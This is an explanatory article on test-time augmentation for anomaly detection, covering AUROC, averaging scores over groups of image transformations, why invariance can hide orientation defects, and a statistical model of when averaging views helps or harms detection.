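# Test-time augmentation for anomaly detection: averaging scores over transformed inputs

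## Anomaly scores, transformed inputs and the basic terms

Anomaly detection is the task of finding inputs that do not fit a body of normal data, such as a fraudulent card payment among ordinary ones or a cracked part on a production line. Most detectors give each input an *anomaly score*, a number that is higher when the input looks less like the training data. In test-time augmentation, the trained detector scores several transformed copies of the input, such as slightly different crops of one photograph, and combines the scores, usually by taking their mean. This can reduce irrelevant variation in the score, but it can also hide an anomaly that shows in only one of the copies. The outcome depends largely on the transformations and on what the model has already learned to ignore.

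### The task

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality", and then make this exact with probability. Suppose normal data follow a distribution with density $p^+(x)$. The anomalies are the inputs whose density is at or below some threshold $\tau$:

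$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\}.$$

Nobody knows $p^+$ for photographs of cars, so a detector has to use examples to estimate where the density is low, or learn a substitute for the density.

In the standard setting, the training examples are all normal. Labelled anomalies are often unavailable, and the few that exist rarely cover everything that could go wrong, such as future kinds of fraud. The detector therefore trains on normal data and first encounters anomalies at test time. This makes the problem harder than ordinary classification, because the training data doesn't show which differences between inputs matter. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a dog whose fur resembles a certain cat's in texture and colour. In raw pixels, the dog can be closer to that cat than some breeds of cat are to one another. If cats are the normal class, the detector has to learn features that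 place the dog far from the cats, without any dogs in its training data.

The literature uses several names for this task inconsistently. Ruff and colleagues would call a dog among cats an anomaly, a rare breed of cat an outlier and a new breed a novelty, but they then drop the distinction because the methods for all three are essentially the same. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) define the terms differently in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. For them, anomaly detection allows for a few anomalies hidden in the training set, novelty detection assumes a clean one, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection usually starts from several normal classes. They also concede that people use the terms interchangeably. A reader can treat the names as synonyms when scoring an input. An *inlier* is an input from the distribution of the training data.

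### Three common scores

If the density $p^+$ were known, $-\log p^+(x)$ would serve as an anomaly score. So would any strictly increasing function of it, because only the order of the scores matters until someone sets a threshold. Detectors use substitutes when the density is unavailable.

One anomaly score is the distance from an input to the nearest training example, measured between their *features*, the lists of numbers that a neural network (the encoder) computes from its inputs. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a version in which DINOv2, a frozen general-purpose image model, computes features for every patch of a few normal reference images. The score of each patch in a test image is the distance between its features and those of the closest reference patch.

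Another anomaly score is reconstruction error. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, trains on normal data, and the score is the squared difference between the input and the rebuilt copy, $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. *Robust and Explainable Detector of Time Series Anomaly via Augmenting Multiclass Pseudo-Anomalies* (2025) uses this as one part of its score because the model is expected to rebuild normal stretches well and anomalous ones badly. But a model can also rebuild anomalies well or normal data badly. Salehi and colleagues point out that even an autoencoder that reconstructs normal images perfectly can produce a large error once the image moves by one pixel. Averaging over views is meant to remove such irrelevant jumps in the score.

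When the normal data have class labels, a classifier's confidence can be used to score anomalies. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel used the negative of the probability a classifier assigns to its top class to flag inputs from outside the training distribution. They also warned that this probability, on its own, is a misleading proxy for confidence.

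Some papers, such as *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), instead define a normality score, which is high for normal inputs. Changing its sign gives an anomaly score.

### AUROC

The usual metric for a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of inliers wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen inlier.

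Suppose three inliers score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three anomalies score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. There are nine ways to pair an anomaly with an inlier. The anomalies at 0.7 and 0.9 score higher than all three inliers, which makes six correct pairs. The anomaly at 0.4 scores higher than two inliers but lower than the one at 0.6, which adds two more. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 88.9%.

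A detector that guesses at random gets 50%, and one that gets less tends to rank anomalies as more normal than normal inputs. Tack and colleagues list some baselines that learn a density for the CIFAR-10 photographs (small pictures of animals and vehicles) and use the likelihood as the score. When the anomalies are images of house numbers, two of these baselines get 8.3%, which means they gave the house number a higher likelihood than the photograph in more than nine pairs out of ten.

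AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it. Averaging scores over views raises AUROC only if it corrects more misordered pairs of one normal and one anomalous input than it creates.

### The one-class benchmark

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from one anomaly detection test built from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images split evenly among ten classes. The experimenter picks one class as normal, say cars, and trains a model on only the 5,000 training images of cars. The 1,000 test images of cars are then inliers, and the 9,000 test images from the other classes are anomalies. The experimenter computes the AUROC, repeats the process with each of the other classes as normal, and averages the ten results.

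Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, used CIFAR-10 to test Deep SVDD, a detector that scores an input by the distance of its features from a fixed centre. *Deep Convolutional Large-Margin $\ell_p$-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists Deep SVDD at 64.8%, CSI at 94.3%, and two later methods, PANDA and MSC, at 96.2% and 97.2%. These results are not fully comparable, because PANDA adapts features that a network had already learned from other images, while Tack and colleagues trained CSI's features from scratch. The figures are also averages over classes that differ widely. CSI reaches 99.1% when cars are normal and 86.4% when cats are.

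The benchmark is still in use, and *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) runs it with ten random seeds for each normal class. It is easier than its name suggests, because the normal class is narrow and almost everything else counts as an anomaly. *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (2026) reverses the proportions, with nine classes normal and one anomalous. The AUROC then averaged about 50% at best, and the anomalous class lay closer to the training data than most normal test images did. That result comes from one family of detectors working on raw pixels and may not hold for others. Still, it suggests interpreting an AUROC in the nineties narrowly, as the ability to tell cars from frogs after seeing only cars. *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks* (2025) objects that using one model per class assumes someone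 knows which model to apply, and it adds a setting in which half the classes are normal at once.

### Scoring several views

Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, describe test-time augmentation as pooling a model's predictions over several transformed versions of a test input. Each transformed copy is a *view*. Applied to an anomaly score $s$ and $K$ transformations $T_1,\dots,T_K$, one of which may leave the input alone, the simplest version is

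$$\bar{s}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(T_k(x)).$$

Suppose the inlier that scored 0.6 in the AUROC example is a photograph of a car with a lamppost at the left edge. Its mirror image scores 0.5, and two crops that leave out the lamppost score 0.2 and 0.1. The mean of all four scores is 0.35, which puts the car below the anomaly at 0.4 and would raise the AUROC to 100% if the other scores stayed the same. But the detector averages over views of every input, so the other scores change too. If the anomaly's score falls from 0.4 to 0.32, the car still scores higher than the anomaly, and averaging has not helped.

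Real view sets tend to be larger. The standard set of Shanmugam and colleagues combines two flips, five crops and three scales to give 30 views per image, with a maximum zoom of only 10%. The technique is also used on sound. *AMAuT* (2025) averages a sound classifier's output over the original recording and two copies shifted in time by 17%, one in each direction. One reason to average is that convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, can change their output when a picture shifts by a few pixels or turns slightly, as *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes. Averaging has drawbacks even in plain classification. With a ResNet-18 network on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Shanmugam and colleagues found that averaging raised overall accuracy, but a little over a third of the labels it changed were wrong afterwards.

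Training augmentation often uses the same crops and flips as test-time augmentation, but it adds the transformed copies to the training data and so affects the model's final weights, which test-time augmentation leaves unchanged. A detector can use either without the other. For example, the large-margin SVDD method of 2026 trains on randomly cropped and flipped CIFAR images but scores each test image once, unaltered.

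Test-time adaptation is easier to confuse with it, since both go by TTA and both may generate views of the test input. Adaptation tunes some of the model's parameters on the test data before the model gives its answer. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) studies methods of this sort for models that link images with text, where the procedure samples many crops and has to select among them. *AMAuT* avoids the clash by writing TTAu for augmentation. There are also methods that compare the views without averaging them and take disagreement among the predictions as a warning sign, which is the approach of *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*

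### Two kinds of transformation

A score $s$ is *invariant* to a set of transformations if $s(T(x)) = s(x)$ for every input $x$ and every $T$ in the set. Averaging any score over a complete group of transformations, such as the four quarter-turns of a square image, makes it exactly invariant to that group, as the next section proves. An invariant score is not necessarily useful, since a score that gives every input the same number is invariant to all transformations but cannot distinguish anomalies from normal inputs.

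So it matters which changes a detector should ignore. An *identity-preserving transformation* is meant to keep a normal input normal. For example, a mirrored photograph of a car is still an ordinary photograph. A *distribution-shifting transformation* is meant to take a normal input outside the training distribution. Turning the same photograph upside down does this because cars in photographs are usually upright.

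Whether a transformation shifts the distribution depends on the data. A close-up patch of textile rotated by 90 degrees still looks like a plausible patch of textile. Tack and colleagues tested this by training a detector on normal images and measuring how well it could tell those images from transformed copies. On one-class CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 85.2% for rotated copies, the highest of the six transformations they tried, and 69.2% for copies passed through a filter that keeps only edges. On a dataset of textures, rotation did not shift the distribution, and random noise was the better choice for shifting it.

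The large-margin SVDD paper crops CIFAR images during training but does not crop images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, because a crop may remove an informative part of the object.

Some detectors use both kinds of transformation in one score. *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2025) computes the cosine similarity between a test image and its nearest training features, and combines it over four rotations of the image and several random crops of each rotation. A normal photograph should still be normal after cropping, but not after three of the four rotations, so combining scores over rotations can be a different operation from averaging them over crops, even where the formulas look alike.

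### Contrastive learning

Many detectors that score several views get their features from *contrastive learning*, which trains an encoder to give chosen pairs of inputs similar features and other pairs dissimilar ones. The standard method for images is SimCLR, introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), which needs no labels. SimCLR makes $2N$ views from a batch of $N$ images, two per image, by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The two views of one image form a positive pair, and the other $2(N-1)$ views in the batch are negatives for both.

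An encoder and a small extra network on top of it turn each view $i$ into a feature vector $z_i$. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, $\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = u^\top v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, which is 1 when they point the same way and $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. For a positive pair $(i,j)$ the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

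where the sum runs over all views in the batch except $i$ itself. The symbol $\tau$ now stands for the *temperature*, a positive constant that sets how sharply differences in similarity count, and has nothing to do with the density threshold. In words, the loss is small when view $i$ is much more similar to its partner than to anything else in the batch. Training lowers the average of this quantity over all positive pairs, which pulls partners together and pushes the rest apart.

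With two images there are four views, so each view has one partner and two negatives. If the partner's similarity is 0.9, the negatives' similarities are 0.1 and −0.2, and the temperature is 0.5, then the fraction is about 0.76 and the loss is about 0.27. If the partner's similarity were only 0.1, the fraction would drop to 0.39 and the loss would rise to 0.94. Chen and colleagues named this loss NT-Xent, but most later papers call it InfoNCE, as *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes.

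The features an encoder learns depend on the transformations used in training. Chen and colleagues suspected that with cropping alone, a network could match two views by colour, since crops of the same picture tend to share a palette. They found that adding colour distortion gave much better features. However, it can also train the encoder to ignore colour, which does no harm when telling cars from frogs but could be a serious problem when spotting discoloured fruit. The SimCLR recipe does not include rotation, while Tack and colleagues based CSI on treating rotated copies of an image as negatives rather than as matching views.

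## How averaging makes a score invariant, and what that costs

Averaging a score over rotations of a square image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees makes it exactly invariant to those rotations, because any one of them followed by another is also one of the four. For example, rotating by 90 degrees and then 270 brings the image back to where it started, and rotating by 180 and then 270 is the same as rotating by 90. A set of transformations is a *group* if it is closed in this way, includes the transformation that changes nothing, and includes a transformation to undo each member. The four rotations form a group. Leaving the image alone and mirroring it left to right also form a group, and combining the mirror with the rotations makes a group of eight.

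The *orbit* of an image $x$ under a group $G$ is the set of all versions the group can produce, $Gx = \{gx : g \in G\}$, where $gx$ is the image after transformation $g$. A photograph of a car has an orbit of four images under the quarter-turns: upright, upside down and on either side. Starting from any of the four gives the same orbit, so every image belongs to exactly one orbit. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) uses this to split a data distribution into a distribution over orbits and a distribution over positions within each orbit. An invariant score can depend on the first part, which for cars covers which car it is and how the photographer framed it, but not on the second, which covers which way up the car is.

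### The proof

Take any score $s$ and average it over a finite group with $|G|$ members:

$$\bar{s}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} s(gx).$$

Now replace $x$ by a transformed copy $hx$, with $h$ in the group:

$$\bar{s}(hx) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} s(ghx) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k \in G} s(kx) = \bar{s}(x).$$

The middle step substitutes $k = gh$. As $g$ runs through the group, $gh$ takes each value in the group exactly once, since only $g = kh^{-1}$ gives $gh = k$. The two sums therefore contain the same terms in a different order.

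Suppose a detector scores a photograph of a machine part 0.2 upright, 0.9 after a quarter-turn, 0.7 upside down and 0.6 after three quarter-turns. The mean is 0.6. If the photograph arrives rotated by a quarter-turn, the detector computes the same scores in a different order, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, so the mean is still 0.6. The other two starting orientations also give 0.6.

The proof holds for any score $s$, even one from an untrained network, and also for averaged features. But it requires averaging over the whole group. Leaving out the last turn gives a mean of 0.6 for the upright photograph and 0.73 for the one turned by 90 degrees. Turns of 0 and 180 degrees form a smaller group, and averaging over them only guarantees that an image and its upside-down copy get the same score. The mean is 0.45 for the upright and upside-down versions, but 0.75 for the two sideways ones.

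Rotating a square image by a right angle only rearranges its pixels, but rotating it by 45 degrees leaves empty corners that the program has to fill in. *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* (2024) extrapolates these corners and uses the error in them at 45 degrees to find objects that the rotation would cut off. Two 45-degree rotations don't exactly reproduce a 90-degree rotation, so finer rotations form a group only approximately.

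For an infinite group, such as all rotations of a disc, the average becomes an integral over the uniform distribution on the group (its Haar measure). Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) note in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* that this average is also exactly invariant. Some groups, such as zooms by any positive factor, have no uniform distribution, because a factor can't be drawn evenly from an unlimited range. In practice people average over a limited range of zooms, and the result depends on the range they choose.

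### The guarantee on squared error

*Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (Zhou, Foit and colleagues, 2026) also gives a guarantee about the error after averaging over a group. The guarantee applies to trained models in general, and *Dimensionless machine learning* (2022) credits the underlying result to Elesedy and Zaidi (2021). The guarantee assumes that the ideal output $t(x)$ and the data distribution are both invariant, the latter meaning that $gX$ has the same distribution as a random input $X$.

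Let $u$ be any invariant function. Then $\mathbb{E}[s(X)u(X)] = \mathbb{E}[s(gX)u(gX)] = \mathbb{E}[s(gX)u(X)]$ for every $g$, and averaging over $g$ gives $\mathbb{E}[s(X)u(X)] = \mathbb{E}[\bar{s}(X)u(X)]$. The difference $s - \bar{s}$ is therefore orthogonal to every invariant function, including $\bar{s} - t$, and the squared error splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}[(s-t)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar{s}-t)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(s-\bar{s})^2].$$

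Averaging removes the last term. If the four orientations were equally common and the machine part's ideal score were 0.5 in each, the mean squared error would be 0.075 for the original score and 0.01 for the averaged score. The difference, 0.065, is the variance of the four original scores.

This doesn't carry over directly to anomaly detection. A score can get closer to its ideal value on average and still move an inlier above an anomaly, which lowers its AUROC. The assumptions can also fail. Zhou and colleagues averaged the outputs of networks that imitate physical simulations, and in many cases this improved the predictions without retraining. It didn't improve them for shear flow, where the equations and boundaries were symmetric but the starting conditions were not. Photographs of cars have a similar asymmetry because nearly all of them are upright.

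### Crops and colour changes

Most views in test-time augmentation don't come from a group. A crop discards pixels, so no transformation can undo it. Changes of brightness can often be undone, but brightening by up to 20% doesn't give a group, because two such changes in a row can brighten an image by 44%. *Same Same But DifferNet* (2020) describes a detector for industrial defects that averages the negative log-likelihood of an image over rotations and changes of brightness and contrast. *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* draws ten random crops per rotation, each keeping between half and all of the image. The proof above doesn't cover either average.

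In these cases, invariance depends on the distribution of views. Let $P_x$ be the distribution of $T(x)$ when the program draws a transformation $T$ at random, and let $\bar{s}(x)$ be the expected score under it. If $P_x = P_{hx}$, then $\bar{s}(x) = \bar{s}(hx)$. For example, the 30 standard views of Shanmugam and colleagues use the centre crop and one crop from each corner, each with its mirror image. Mirroring the input swaps the left and right corners but produces the same 30 views, so the average is invariant to mirroring. It isn't invariant to a small shift, which moves every crop.

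If the distributions differ, the gap depends on how much they differ. Their *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of views. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no views. If $s$ always lies between $a$ and $b$, then

$$|\bar{s}(x) - \bar{s}(hx)| \le (b-a)\,\mathrm{TV}(P_x, P_{hx}).$$

To see why, let $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ be the two probabilities of a view $v$. The gap is the absolute value of $\sum_v (p(v)-q(v))\,s(v)$. Since $p$ and $q$ each sum to 1, subtracting the midpoint $(a+b)/2$ from every score leaves this sum unchanged. Each shifted score then has absolute value at most $(b-a)/2$, and the differences $|p(v)-q(v)|$ add up to twice the total variation distance.

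Suppose a program averages scores over nine crops, each starting one pixel to the right of the last, and a second photograph of the same scene is shifted one pixel to the right. The two photographs share eight of their nine crops, so the distance between their distributions of views is 1/9. For a score between 0 and 1, the averages therefore differ by at most 0.11. A shift of four pixels raises this bound to 0.44. After nine pixels the photographs share no crops, and the bound is 1, the full range of the score. Now suppose the program instead multiplies brightness by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second photograph is 10% brighter than the first. Relative to the first photograph, the second one's views have brightness factors between 0.88 and 1.32, and the bound is about 0.27 if no pixel reaches the maximum brightness.

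Drawing views at random also adds sampling error. With $n$ independent views, the standard error of the mean is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score across views of that input. For a score between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is at most 0.5, so the standard error is at most 0.16 with ten views and 0.05 with a hundred. The gap between the computed scores of $x$ and $hx$ is at most the bound above plus the sampling errors of the two means. Using the same list of transformations every time makes the score repeatable but not invariant, since the list can still produce different views from $x$ and $hx$.

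Random sampling is also the usual way to approximate an average over a continuous group. Zhou and colleagues describe this approach, including the extreme case of sampling only one group element. With a single random rotation, the score has the same distribution whatever the image's original orientation, but its value can still change between runs.

In a second kind of approximate invariance, the transformations form a group but the data distribution stays only roughly the same under them. Chen, Dobriban and Lee show that averaging over orbits then reduces variance (covered in the next section) but adds some bias. The balance between the two depends partly on a Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the original and transformed data, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

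### The upside-down part

Invariance makes detection worse when the transformation itself is the defect. Suppose a machine must receive parts upright, so an upside-down part is an anomaly. In the earlier example, the detector scores the upright part 0.2 and the upside-down one 0.7, which ranks them correctly by a wide margin. After averaging over the four turns, both score 0.6.

Averaging over the full group gives an inlier $x$ and an anomaly $a = hx$ the same score, $\bar{s}(a) = \bar{s}(x)$, for any transformation $h$ in the group, however well the original score separated them. If every anomaly is a transformed inlier, the averaged scores of anomalies and inliers have the same distribution. AUROC counts a tie as half a correct pair, so the expected AUROC is 50%. More training cannot fix this as long as the detector averages over the full group.

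The same limit applies to anything invariant, including networks with the symmetry built in. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) bounds the accuracy of invariant classifiers. An invariant classifier must give every image in an orbit the same label, so its accuracy on that orbit can't exceed the frequency of the most common true label. If an orbit is half normal and half anomalous, the limit is 50%. If a part is equally likely to arrive in each of the four orientations and only one is acceptable, the limit is 75%, which the classifier reaches by rejecting every part.

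*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) weights the labels by how likely each input is, and calls the probability of the minority labels in an orbit its *total dissent*. If 1% of the parts on a production line arrive upside down and nothing else goes wrong, the total dissent adds up to 1%. An invariant classifier could then be 99% accurate while missing every upside-down part. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the anomalies are, so it would reveal the failure. For regression, *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) instead uses the variance of the correct output within an orbit, which an invariant model can't explain.

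If the user wants to check orientation, the detector can score it directly. *RECON* (2025) does this with handwritten digits rotated by random angles. Digits from 0 to 4 counted as normal if they were within 60 degrees of upright, and digits from 5 to 9 if they were within 90 degrees. The anomaly score was based on how far a digit's estimated orientation deviated from the orientations in the training data, which is information that averaging over rotations removes.

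Averaging over crops causes a milder version of the problem. The total variation bound applies to any two inputs, including a good part and a scratched one. If the scratch appears in only one of ten equally likely crops, and the other nine are identical for the two parts, their average scores can differ by at most a tenth of the score's range.

### The minimum over the orbit

The mean is only one way to combine the scores of an orbit. The minimum,

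$$s_{\min}(x) = \min_{g \in G} s(gx),$$

is also exactly invariant, because every starting orientation gives the same set of scores. So are the maximum and the median. None of them can tell an upside-down part from an upright one, but they can rank other anomalies differently.

The machine part with scores 0.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 has a mean of 0.6 and a minimum of 0.2. A scratched part with scores 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 has a mean of 0.7 and a minimum of 0.5. The minimum therefore separates the two parts by three times as much as the mean does. This is because a detector trained on upright parts gives high scores to most sideways or upside-down views, whether the part is scratched or not. Those views supply three of the four scores in each mean, while the minimum here is the score of the upright view alone.

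But a single misleading view can make the minimum low. An anomaly with scores 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 has a higher mean than the good part, at 0.65, but a lower minimum, at 0.1. Adding views can lower the minimum but never raise it, so both inliers and anomalies have more chances to look normal.

Random sampling also works less well for the minimum, because one of the sampled views has to be close to the best one. Suppose a part looks normal only within 10 degrees of upright. Twenty random angles will all miss that range about 32% of the time, which is one reason to search for the best view instead of sampling at random.

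Researchers in image recognition already use this search, which they call canonicalization. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) searches an image and its transformed versions for the one with the lowest *energy*, a number meant to approximate the negative log-likelihood of a natural image. For a rotated photograph this is probably the upright version, and for one with a colour cast it is probably the version in ordinary light. To avoid checking every candidate, the method uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new candidate based on the results so far.

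*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) uses an OOD score as the energy, so the result is exactly the minimum over the orbit. According to the paper, when a class has no clear pose, a low score marks a typical view, not necessarily the correct one. The user must also specify the right group in advance. Both methods treat the transformation as damage to repair before recognition. On a production line, they would turn the upside-down part the right way up before inspecting it.

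### Rotated reference images

A nearest-neighbour detector offers another option, which is to transform the stored normal images and leave the test image alone. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of reference images, $f$ the encoder and $d$ a distance between features. The ordinary score is $s(x) = \min_{r \in \mathcal{M}} d(f(x), f(r))$. With a rotated copy of every reference image added, it becomes

$$s_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) = \min_{r \in \mathcal{M},\, g \in G} d(f(x), f(gr)).$$

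Unlike the mean or the minimum over the orbit, this score isn't automatically invariant. It is invariant if the encoder satisfies

$$d(f(hx), f(hr)) = d(f(x), f(r))$$

for all images $x$ and $r$ and every $h$ in the group. In words, turning both images by the same amount must not change the distance between their features. The distance from $hx$ to the reference $gr$ then equals the distance from $x$ to $h^{-1}gr$, which is also in the set, so the minimum stays the same. Under this condition $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ also equals the minimum of $s$ over the orbit, at the cost of encoding the test image only once.

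An encoder meets the condition if rotating its input only reorders or rotates its features in a way that preserves distances. A fully invariant encoder meets it trivially, but then the rotated references duplicate the originals. Ordinary encoders aren't guaranteed to meet it. *Optimizing PatchCore for Few/many-shot Anomaly Detection* (2023) notes that convolutional networks aren't built to handle rotation this way, and reports weaker results for categories whose normal images vary strongly in rotation. With such an encoder, a defect-free part lying on its side may still be farther from its rotated references than an upright part is from the originals.

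In *AnomalyDINO*, Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues (2024) tested rotated references in a detector that matches an image's DINOv2 patch features to those of reference images and averages the largest 1% of the distances. On screws from MVTec-AD, a benchmark of industrial photographs, rotating a single reference image raised the AUROC from 65.6% to 89.2%. The test screws lie at various angles, and a single photograph shows only one of them. The gains were smaller for hazelnuts, cables and wood. Damm and colleagues found the rotations unnecessary when there were enough reference images to show the variation already.

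The extra rotated references also left scoring time unchanged at 0.055 seconds per test image, in timings with one reference image and no background masking. Only preparation took longer, rising from 0.17 to 0.51 seconds. Averaging over the same rotations at test time would require the encoder to process every rotated copy of every test image.

But matching by patch, unlike rotating the whole image, can pair each test patch with a reference patch from a different rotation. A component that points the wrong way on an otherwise upright circuit board may therefore still have a close match. Even with an ideal encoder, the score can be lower than the minimum over the orbit of the whole image. Rotated references reduced AUROC on three of the four circuit-board categories in VisA, another industrial benchmark. Damm and colleagues attribute this to bent or rotated connectors, which look more normal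 once the reference set includes rotated patches.

The transistors in MVTec-AD are a real example of the upside-down part, since normal ones all have the same orientation and a rotated one is defective. Damm and colleagues show a misplaced transistor that the detector found with the original reference image but missed after they added rotated copies. The effect on the whole category was small.

In *SubspaceAD*, Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev (2026) measured a larger loss with a different detector. Their detector fits a low-dimensional subspace to the features of the normal images and scores each patch by its squared distance from that subspace. They normally add 30 randomly rotated copies of each reference image, except for transistors. When they added rotated copies for transistors too, the AUROC for transistors with one reference image fell from 96.6% to 89.1%, and its standard deviation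 over five runs rose from 0.8 to 7.5 points. With four reference images, the AUROC fell from 96.3% to 93.4%.

These results stay well above 50% partly because the category contains defects other than rotation, and partly because fitting a subspace to random rotations doesn't make the score exactly invariant.

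## When averaging improves detection and when it harms it

Averaging can improve a detector without making its score invariant to any transformation. If an inspector photographs the same part four times and averages the four scores, random camera noise partly cancels out, but the average still changes when the part is upside down. Conversely, if a detector already gives every image and its mirror image the same score, averaging the two scores changes nothing because there is no difference between them to average out.

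### A model of the score

Suppose the score of view $k$ of input $i$ is a sum of three terms:

$$s_{ik} = \mu_c + b_i + e_{ik}.$$

The first term is the mean score of the input's class, with $c=0$ for inliers and $c=1$ for anomalies. The second is the input's own offset, with variance $t_c^2$. For example, an unusual model of car may score higher than a typical one in every crop. The third, with variance $v_c^2$, is the error of one view, such as the effect of a lamppost that appears in only some crops. Averaging $n$ views does not change the offset, but it divides the variance of the error by $n$ if the view errors are independent.

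Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu (2015), in *Correcting AUC for Measurement Error*, discuss the same model for medical tests, where patients differ from one another and each patient's reading also varies from day to day. If every term is normally distributed, the AUROC has a simple formula. Subtract a random inlier's average score from a random anomaly's. The difference is also normal, its mean is the gap $D = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, a step that *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) proves in a few lines. With $n$ views per input,

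$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{t_0^2+t_1^2+(v_0^2+v_1^2)/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

With $D=2$ and all four variances equal to 1, averaging four views instead of one raises the AUROC from 84.1% to 89.7%. Using ten views raises it only to 91.1%. No number of views can raise it above 92.1%, because averaging doesn't reduce the variation between inputs.

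Averaging over a complete group of transformations works better than averaging over random draws. Suppose parts arrive in random orientations and all of the view error comes from the orientation. Averaging over the four quarter-turns then removes the error instead of dividing it by four, and gives an AUROC of 92.1%.

How much averaging can raise AUROC also depends on how good the detector already is. With these variances, averaging over unlimited views multiplies the number inside $\Phi$ by 1.41. This lifts an AUROC of 84% to 92%, but one of 60% only to 64%. A real example comes from Rosner and colleagues, who evaluated a urine test for recent painkiller use as a screen for kidney trouble in 1,209 Swiss women. Variation between repeat measurements made up about 35% of the variance among women with kidney trouble and 50% among the rest. Yet they estimated that removing all of this noise would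 raise the AUROC only from 58.9% to 61.8%.

If $D$ is negative, averaging makes detection worse. With $D=-1$ and the same variances, the AUROC falls from 30.9% for one view to 24.0% for unlimited views. $D$ is negative for the density models that rank house numbers as more normal than the CIFAR-10 photographs they trained on, so reducing noise by averaging would make them misrank the images more consistently.

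### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes normal distributions. When the distributions aren't normal, removing noise can lower the AUROC even when anomalies score higher on average. Suppose that, apart from view errors, every inlier scores 0, 60% of the anomalies score −0.1 and the other 40% score 10. If each view adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, one view gives an AUROC of about 68%, because the noise makes the lower-scoring anomalies score above a random inlier nearly half the time. With unlimited views, those anomalies always score below the inliers, and the AUROC drops to 40%.

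The scale of the score also matters when averaging. Taking logarithms of single scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, but taking them before averaging can change the order of the means. For example, if one input scores 0.01 and 0.5 in its two views and another scores 0.2 in both, the first has the higher mean score but the lower mean log-score. Averaging probabilities can therefore rank the same test images differently from averaging log-probabilities, even when both come from the same network.

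Independence is harder to judge. If the program draws its views at random for each input, their errors are independent as long as $b_i$ includes everything the views of that input share. They can share a lot. For example, a lamppost in the middle of the picture appears in every crop, so its effect belongs to $b_i$ and averaging more crops will not remove it. Suppose someone estimates $v_c^2 = 1$ from single photographs, but half of that variance is error shared by all views of a photograph. The average of ten views then has the same error variance as the average of about 1.8 independent ones. The AUROC is 87.2% instead of 91.1%, and unlimited views would raise it only to 87.6%.

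The model also assumes that every view separates the classes by the same gap. Crops often violate this assumption because they may leave out the defect. If an anomaly looks normal in half of the possible views, the average gap falls from 2 to 1, and even averaging unlimited views gives an AUROC of only 76.0%. The upside-down part from the previous section is the extreme case, because averaging over all four turns reduces its gap to zero.

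### The break-even point

The formula with $n=1$ describes one random view, but a detector normally scores the original image. The original may well be better than a random view, because it contains everything the camera recorded and looks like the images the detector trained on.

Suppose the original has a gap of 2 and the same total variance as a single view, so its AUROC is 84.1%. If transforming the image shrinks the gap to $D'$, averaging $n$ views beats the original only when

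$$\frac{D'}{D} > \sqrt{\frac{t_0^2+t_1^2+(v_0^2+v_1^2)/n}{t_0^2+t_1^2+v_0^2+v_1^2}}.$$

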